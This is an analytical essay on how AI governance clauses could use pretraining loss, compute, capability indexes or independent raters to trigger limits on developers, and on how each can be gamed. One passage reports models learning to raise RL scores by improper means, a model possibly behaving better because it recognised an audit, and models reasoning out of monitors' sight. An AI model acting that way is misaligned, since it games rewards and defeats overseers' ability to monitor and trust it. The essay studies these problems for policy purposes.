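Kaplan's second objection applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. Pretraining loss has been a good guide to progress partly because researchers wanted it as low as possible. Under a limit, a developer close to it would want a higher loss, as long as the finished model stayed just as good.

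According to Kaplan, a developer could easily raise a model's measured loss without weakening the model after RL. It could change how it winds down the learning rate (the size of the adjustments a model makes as it trains) in the last part of pretraining. It could add training objectives besides predicting the next token. It could also let the format of the test text drift from that of the training data, which makes the text harder to predict. None of these requires a lie, and the developer could give an innocent technical reason for each.

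The trick also has little downside for the developer, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss and won't complain when it rises. Kaplan argues that a capability index is safer, because a developer that wants a lower score must either make its product worse or lie about the result, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie. This resembles the reasoning about credit raters, who had to lose more from being caught than they gained from a false grade.

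But Kaplan's charts also suggest an easy way to lower a capability score. He tested Claude models in Anthropic's best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configuration available to the public. A developer could report an accurate score for a modest configuration, with a short limit on reasoning time, and use a better configuration inside the company. If METR's tentative explanation is right, the choice of configuration would affect scores more for some models than for others.

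His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier RL on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards. A flaw in one of them can teach a model to raise its score by improper means. He offers some evidence that better pretraining helps. Four recent Claude models went through the same training after pretraining, and an automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

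Four models is a small sample. Kaplan also admits that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the audit. Rules about payments or access would not prevent this kind of manipulation, because nobody at the company needs to intend it.

The strongest argument for OpenAI's side is that better pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this is happening. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became somewhat less readable, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier Claude models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. Kaplan expects stronger monitoring models to make up for much of the lost ability to monitor. That is a guess about future monitors, and Pachocki proposed his limit because he would rather see them first.

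### Whose test, and in what units?

OpenAI and Anthropic both produced their own evidence. OpenAI measured loss on its private codebase, and Anthropic runs the system that produces its capability scores. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the heights of the two loss curves cannot be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore does not show that it predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761.

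Loss per token depends partly on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens, the loss is 200 ÷ 250 = 0.80 per token. If the other cuts it into 290 shorter tokens, the loss is 200 ÷ 290 = 0.69. A limit that stops models with a loss below 0.70 would stop the second model but not the first. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for the change.

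Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, proposed dividing by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens, which would give both models in the example the same score. He also showed that two developers can share a test. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, using the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819. He called this access a special case.

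Sharing the test with every competitor would create a new problem, because each of them could train on it. OpenAI uses its own codebase because other text might have leaked into the training data, and a model that has memorised a test looks better than it is. An OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4.5* called the codebase a "very good held out" test because the company knows it is not public.

With a limit in force, though, a developer would be tempted to do the opposite and keep text similar to the test out of pretraining, because memorising the test would lower its model's loss and bring the limit closer. If the test were made of code, a developer would be tempted to pretrain on less code and teach programming later through RL. A test made of general text would be easier to protect from this, because a developer cannot do without general text, but Pachocki chose code because OpenAI relies on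 it most to judge progress today.

Outsiders cannot repeat either company's measurements. OpenAI has said that it used only a small amount of test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts this. Investors could sue a listed company that published a false figure, which gives some protection against manipulation. Mowshowitz expected the risk of lawsuits to make Anthropic slow to publish a figure, because investors could challenge every choice behind it, but the company published one within two weeks.

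### Training compute

The Illinois, California and New York laws already rely on a measured number, as all three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute appealed to regulators because large training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, which a government can track, and because researchers could roughly predict a model's abilities from the scale of its training. A developer would also find compute difficult to fake, since its chip suppliers and power companies keep their own records.

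However, compute has become a poor guide to ability. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often much less. Better algorithms made up for the lower compute. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in a single run. This admission is credible because it is inconvenient for Anthropic, which has asked since June for the threshold to fall to 10^25. A tenfold cut would bring many of these models back within the rules, but further progress in algorithms would make the lower threshold less effective too.

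A broader limit could cover all the compute a company uses to improve its models, including experiments and RL, but somebody would have to decide what counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that holds up even if companies relabel their work to escape it. Counting everything an AI company does would be safest, but it would leave no room for safety research. They therefore propose exclusions, though they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Even if a regulator measured electricity use exactly, it would still have to judge whether an experiment was safety research.

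### Capability indexes

The index Kaplan favours began with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a statistical method common in school testing, to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model at the same time. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index can score a model from any subset of the benchmarks. This is convenient for researchers but a weakness in a trigger, because a developer that supplied its own results could leave out the benchmarks on which its model did best.

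Epoch AI publishes a lower and an upper bound with each score. For three record-setting models of spring 2026, they are:

| Model | Released | Score | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.55 | 156.10 to 161.24 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.71 | 158.95 to 164.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.48 | 159.33 to about 165 |

Suppose a clause set its limit at 160. GPT-5.4 Pro's published score would be below the limit and the other two models' scores above it, but 160 lies within the uncertainty bounds of all three, so none of them can be firmly placed on either side. This uncertainty covers three months of releases by the leading companies.

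According to the same *Epoch AI* notes, Anthropic's version of the index draws on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic gives Fable 5 a score of 169.9, more than seven points above Epoch's. If the limit were 165, the model would exceed it on Anthropic's index but not on the public one. This example involves no cheating, and the developer's index is the stricter one here.

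### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is easier to understand. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the tasks to a model and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR is an outside body, which gives its measure an advantage over figures that developers calculate themselves.

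The estimates have become very imprecise. Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR had found that horizons double roughly every four months. At that pace, going from 5 to 66 hours takes 3.7 doublings, or about fifteen months of progress.

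*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November, and METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result depends on the researchers' opinion. Computers can mark short, tidy tasks, but the tasks that best resemble real research need a human judge, and human judgement brings the bias that a numerical trigger was meant to avoid.

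Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks were unrealistic and that the sample of people who timed them was small and biased. METR had acknowledged that all of its original tasks were scored automatically and that very few penalized mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's time horizons with OpenAI's data on its own research work and found that AI manages much shorter tasks in that work. If he is right, a trigger based on the benchmark would fire too early. Drafters could raise the threshold to correct for a constant gap, but Naam found that the gap was growing.

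The result also depends on the success rate chosen. METR publishes time horizons at both 50 and 80 percent, and the 80 percent figures are much shorter. For a clause about dangerous abilities, 50 percent may be too high a threshold, because an attacker who can try twenty times needs only one success. A customer using the model to do its accounts would want a rate above 80 percent.

### The judgements left in a numerical clause

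Suppose D, Anthropic and OpenAI settled all of this and signed a promise like the one Pachocki has in mind:

> D may not use or release a model with a log-perplexity below 0.70 until its monitoring reaches the agreed milestone.

The drafters would first have had to choose 0.70 as the trigger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki picked out the range 0.68 to 0.70 by extrapolation. A grade of C at least means that a panel considers the conduct mediocre, but 0.70 doesn't correspond to any particular danger, so nobody could say afterwards whether the clause had taken effect too early or too late.

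They would also need a rule for uncertain measurements. A time-horizon limit of 24 hours would stop Claude Opus 4.6 if the clause used the top of the interval, 66 hours, but not if it used the central estimate, 12 hours. Using the top resembles Anthropic's precaution in May 2025, when the company treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. If the clause applied only when the bottom of the interval passed the limit, D would gain from imprecise measurement and have no reason to help METR find longer tasks. If it applied when the top passed the limit, D would gain from helping METR narrow the interval.

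Kaplan's alternative uses several measures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he would track a capability index after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Loss would remain as an early warning, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would also wait for a period before using a new model to build its successor. This would be harder to manipulate than a loss limit alone, but someone must decide what to do when the measures disagree. Suppose each of four measures wrongly flags a safe model 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A clause triggered by any one measure would stop about 19 percent of safe models. If each measure catches a dangerous model 80 percent of the time, a clause that requires all four would catch only 41 percent.

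The end of the ban would depend even more on judgement. A computer can check whether a model has reached 0.69, but there is no comparable way to measure whether monitoring is good enough to go further. Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, does not specify how well the successor must work, on which models, or who tests it. By then D would have a finished model it could not use, and every week of delay would cost it money. Whoever decided whether the milestone had been met would face the same pressure Karnofsky felt at Anthropic.

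## Which safeguards make a rating harder to influence?

Whether a clause relies on a grade or a number, someone has to make a judgment that the developer would like to influence. No experiment seems to have tested ways to protect the raters of AI developers from this influence. The best evidence comes from factories in western India, where economists changed who chose, paid and checked the pollution auditors, then measured the factories' emissions.

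### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to commission a yearly audit from a private firm. Auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. A plant that files no report can lose its water and electricity. The High Court created the scheme with several safeguards. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

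Each plant picked and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, though a proper one typically cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped measurements and made up the figures.

The economists worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, and the auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees an audit, and the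 least accurate quarter got 35,000.

| | Plants that chose and paid their auditors | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' soot and dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of soot and dust readings broke the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. The new system removed most of the false reports, but auditors still reported suspiciously many plants just inside the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

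The new system also led plants to pollute less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. They argue that each would be weak alone. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. Repeat measurements would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

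Gujarat already had certification, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a certificate, but 29% of readings were still false passes. The new state verifier laws also depend heavily on certification and the threat of removal.

### Nine developers instead of 473 plants

Random assignment should help with AI, because a developer that cannot choose its rater cannot drop a strict one. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, whereas CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described the AI evaluators as a handful of small groups. With three qualified raters, a developer would get its favourite a third of the time and could build relationships with all three in advance. It could also still influence raters in other ways, such as by offering them jobs.

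Repeat checks also need a different design. If a rater gave two verdicts a year and 20 percent were checked, a check would happen about once every two and a half years, too rarely to deter anyone or establish a pattern. With so few verdicts, a second team could check every one. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the repeat checks audited a different class of plant, so they never competed for the work they were checking. A government testing body, such as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could do the repeat checks for AI.

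Re-checking a rating is harder when the rating depends on judgment. Two teams can measure a plant's chimney with the same instruments, and large differences that always favour the plant suggest cheating. Two teams can also run the same biology test on a frozen copy of a model. But they may honestly disagree about whether a containment plan is adequate. The two researchers who scored the White House pledges often disagreed, though they worked on the same team. Paying raters for accuracy on such judgments would be even more doubtful, since it would mostly reward them for agreeing with whoever checked them.

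The researchers raised the money for the experiment. They did not test whether plants would pay into a common fund year after year, or who should run such a fund.

### The independence letter

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company and control what they write. Companies should use several evaluation organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak freely to the company's board. Companies should not be able to sue evaluators or cut their funding for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments.

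Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, Stuart Russell of the AI Safety Index panel, and the heads of Guidelight and SaferAI all signed it in a personal capacity. People involved in three of the ratings that are likely candidates for the C clause therefore agree on what a rater needs.

The independence condition requires, at minimum, that the company not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. On a plain reading, Accenture, whose appointment Anthropic announced the same day, fails this condition because the two companies already have a partnership. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also pointed out this conflict. Anthropic has partly conceded the point, telling AFP that it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that funding should eventually come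 "from pooled or government sources."

The minimum still allows a company to choose its evaluator and pay it a flat fee. Gujarat's auditors made up their readings under that arrangement, but the letter's other conditions, especially publication, would make fabricating results riskier for an AI evaluator.

OpenAI's first agreements show how a company can satisfy the wording of a condition without providing what the C clause needs. On 16 November it signed up four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains that each has its own focus. Apollo's team of six, for example, will spend four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers. Together the four cover a good range of questions, but if Apollo makes a mistake, nobody else is answering the same question.

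Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This right is valuable, and a contract could also attach a consequence to the refusal.

The letter protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, staff who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less, even if the evaluator has good formal access.

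### Who should pay?

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common AI Assessment Fund to which developers would contribute. Their model is the TÜV, the German inspection bodies. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Its inspectors worked for all the owners together, so no single owner could stop paying an inspector who condemned his boiler.

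There were many boiler owners, though, whereas a fund for frontier AI would have perhaps nine contributors. If it charged them by revenue, two or three companies would probably supply most of the money and could threaten to leave. To address this, *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a proposal on an online forum, recommends mixing contributions from companies, governments and donors so that no funder is indispensable, and keeping companies off the auditors' boards. Making contributions compulsory by law would work better still.

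Public funding removes developers' financial leverage over a rater but exposes the rater to political pressure. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has criticized METR's ties to Anthropic. If METR had relied on a federal grant, his criticism might have threatened its budget.

Donations can leave raters dependent on a few funders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 of the reports that developers publish with their models. Developers did 68 percent of these evaluations themselves. The same few outside groups appeared across developers, and a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funded them. Changing who pays also doesn't give raters more access.

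### How much can an auditor establish?

Raters could also attach a confidence level to each verdict, so that a two-week test and a six-month investigation do not carry equal weight in a contract. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes less on trust and looks at the whole company. At level 4, the auditor checks continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company.

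They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. This is a problem for the C clause, because a developer threatened with a release ban has the most reason to deceive, and the audits that would catch the deception are not yet available. A drafter could reasonably let a level 1 verdict trigger a published explanation, and require at least level 2 for more serious consequences.

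Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI or might do so, including METR, Apollo and SaferAI. They therefore have an interest in the growth of auditing, which makes their account of its current limits more persuasive.

Several of their other suggestions would fit into a contract. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and staff would face a waiting period between jobs at an auditor and jobs at a developer. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would also state the assumptions behind each finding, which would expire when those assumptions no longer held, since a change to a model can make a finding misleading within days. Under the C clause, a developer could not then rely on a good grade earned before a major change to release the model after it. Because the field is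 small, the waiting period would keep some of the few people who understand these models out of work they are qualified to do.

Narrowing the question a reviewer must answer can also make a rating harder to influence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) considers reviews that assess only whether a company follows its own framework. The reviewer can translate the framework into a list of specific controls and check whether each one exists. For example, a vague promise to "restrict access to model weights" might become a check that nobody outside a named group can copy them. Such checks leave the reviewer less room for a generous interpretation than a general judgement of safety would.

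They also discuss what should follow from a bad review. A company could delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Even their most demanding package requires compliance only in the key areas. That seems right, because if an out-of-date training record could trigger a ban, there would be constant false alarms. But a compliance review inherits the faults of the framework it checks against, as the Illinois audits will.

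The reviews also create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving an outside party at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one well-known case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Companies can limit the risk by logging which files a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. But each of these measures also gives the company a little more knowledge of, and control over, what the reviewer is looking for.

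### Insurers instead of hired verifiers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would replace verifiers hired by developers with someone who loses money by being wrong. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that licensed verifiers chosen by developers will compete on leniency, as credit raters did. He thinks licensing would not prevent this because a government able to check the verifiers' technical judgements would hardly need them.

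One proposal would require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, or pay a specialist to do it, and base the premium on the result. An insurer that was too lenient would pay more in claims, and one that was too strict would lose clients to rivals. No other rater in this field loses money on both kinds of mistake. The government would only have to set the minimum coverage and check that insurers were solvent.

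Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and he thinks this still works because the people who buy a product such as a toaster are the ones it could injure. But much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who aren't customers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is a better parallel because the insurers that fund its car ratings also have to pay for crashes.

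Insurance would also remove the fixed threshold in most cases, because a slightly worse assessment would bring a slightly higher premium. Weil expects insurers to charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which would give developers a reason to be more transparent. Insurance would still act as a rating trigger if the law required cover and no insurer would provide it, since the developer would then have to stop.

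Weil admits that relying on insurers is a problem when the risk is catastrophic. Suppose a developer's work carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, but an insurer with $20 billion to lose faces an expected loss of only $20 million, so its premium would reflect 2 percent of the expected damage. For such risks, he writes, insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He suggests public oversight for these cases and a scheme like the one for American nuclear reactors, in which every operator owes a share of the damage from an accident at any reactor. He also argues that the measures an insurer would demand against ordinary losses, such as better containment, would reduce the chance of a disaster.

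That last argument is plausible for containment but weaker for biological weapons, where a developer might have no small claims before a very large one. Insurers also pay only for harm that a court can trace to the developer. AIG badly misjudged the mortgage securities it insured, even though its own capital was at risk. Weil acknowledges that having money at stake is not enough by itself. His proposal handles ordinary harms better than the others do, but the C clause mainly concerns extreme harms.

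### Two votes out of three

If no single rater is safe from influence, a contract can ask several the same question. Suppose each of three raters misses a real breach 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the clause takes effect when at least two of them report a breach, it fails when two or three of them miss it:

> 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4 percent.

If the developer has captured one rater, who will always clear it, both of the others must catch a breach to trigger the clause. They do so 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time, so the clause misses 36 percent of breaches. That is worse than relying on one honest rater, who would miss 20 percent, but much better than relying on one captured rater, who would miss them all.

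The table adds a false alarm rate, on the assumption that each honest rater wrongly reports a breach 10 percent of the time.

| Rule | Misses, all raters honest | Misses, one rater captured | False alarms, all honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 20% | 100% | 10% |
| Two of three must report a breach | 10.4% | 36% | 2.8% |
| Any one of three is enough | 0.8% | 4% | 27.1% |

A second vote also makes capture less profitable. In the earlier example, holding back a model would cost D $500 million. If D is in breach, capturing a sole rater cuts the chance of a ban from 80 percent to zero, which is worth $400 million to D. Capturing one of three raters cuts the chance from 89.6 to 64 percent, which is worth $128 million. But $128 million is still far more than a small nonprofit has to lose, and once D has captured one rater, capturing a second would be worth another $320 million.

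Using three raters hardly helps a developer whose score is close to the threshold. If each rater had a 47 percent chance of placing Google DeepMind, with its score of 2.01, below the threshold, at least two of them would do so about 46 percent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent. Suppose the developer withholds the crucial document from all three raters in 10 percent of breaches, so all three miss those, and each rater independently misses about 11 percent of the rest, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20 percent. The two-of-three rule then misses 13.1 percent of breaches instead of 10.4, and the any-one-of-three rule misses 10.1 percent instead of 0.8. If every mistake came from shared evidence, three raters would be no better than one.

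AI raters rely on the same company documents, funders and young science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from results that hold outside the test settings. Adding raters does not correct an error in a method they all use. It would help more if one rater interviewed staff, another tested the model and a third read the internal monitoring records, provided they all then answered the same question.

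### Redrafting the C clause

The original clause had one rater, one threshold and one drastic consequence. A version for contracts between D and its customers could read:

> Three bodies, R, S and T, each decide every six months, and after any serious incident, whether the developer, D, can contain its most capable models. An independent administrator draws the bodies by lot from an agreed list, and draws a replacement within 60 days if one closes or withdraws. A common fund pays each body the same fixed fee. If one body decides against D, D has 30 days to publish a plan to fix the fault, and customers pay 1 percent less until that body is satisfied. If two bodies decide against D, D may not release or internally use a model that they judge more capable than its last until two bodies are satisfied. Customers may withhold all payment while D breaks this rule. If D refuses a body the access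 that D's own risk assessors have, or ends its work early, that body counts as having decided against D. D may correct factual errors before a decision is published, but may appeal only if a body was dishonest, made an obvious mistake of fact or failed to examine the matter. A ban continues during the appeal.

Having three bodies rate each developer triples the work. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each. Three teams of that size at each of the five leading American developers would require 90 people who can judge a frontier model. The field probably could not supply them today without hiring from the developers, and the administrator would have few candidates to draw from.

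The graded consequences soften the cliff effect that made rating clauses destructive in credit markets. They also match each penalty to the reliability of its evidence, because acting on a single adverse verdict misses little but produces many false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 27.1 percent per round, a blameless developer would face the smaller penalty in about 47 percent of years. If every customer had this clause, the 1 percent discount would cost a developer with $50 billion in revenue about $42 million a month. The developer would fight hard to reduce the discount, and a drafter who gave way might end up with a penalty too small to notice.

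Requiring a second body to confirm a breach cuts false bans to 2.8 percent of rounds, or one year in eighteen. But it also misses the 10.4 percent of breaches that at least two of the three bodies fail to report, and it causes some delay, since nothing stops a release until the second verdict arrives. Calling in S and T only after R had reported a breach would cost less, but R could then protect D by staying silent, so capturing R alone would be enough to prevent a ban.

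Refused access needs an automatic consequence, as Gujarat's experience shows. About 30 percent of the plants there filed no audit in a given year, even though the regulator could close them for it, and the new system did not change that. Some had good reasons, such as having shut down or changed products, but others took the risk. Under part 4, a refusal automatically counts as an adverse verdict, so nobody has to decide whether to punish it. However, D sometimes has a legitimate reason to refuse, such as protecting a customer's data or legal advice. The contract would have to list those exceptions, and D's lawyers would try to lengthen the list. A hostile or careless body might also demand more access than it needed, knowing that D could not safely refuse.

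The grounds for appeal are narrow because broader ones would give D another set of people to persuade. If an appeal panel wrongly overturned one in five justified bans, the clause would miss 28 percent of breaches instead of 10.4 percent. However, D may lose a product launch to a ban that the panel eventually lifts.

If the clause says how to replace a rating body, it will not lapse when one shuts down. But during the 60 days before the replacement starts, a ban requires both remaining bodies to decide against D, so the miss rate rises to 36 percent, the same as if D had captured the missing body. D would therefore gain from driving out a strict body, perhaps by threatening to sue it. Choosing the replacement by lottery makes this less attractive, because D cannot know which body will come next, but only if the list includes a stricter one.
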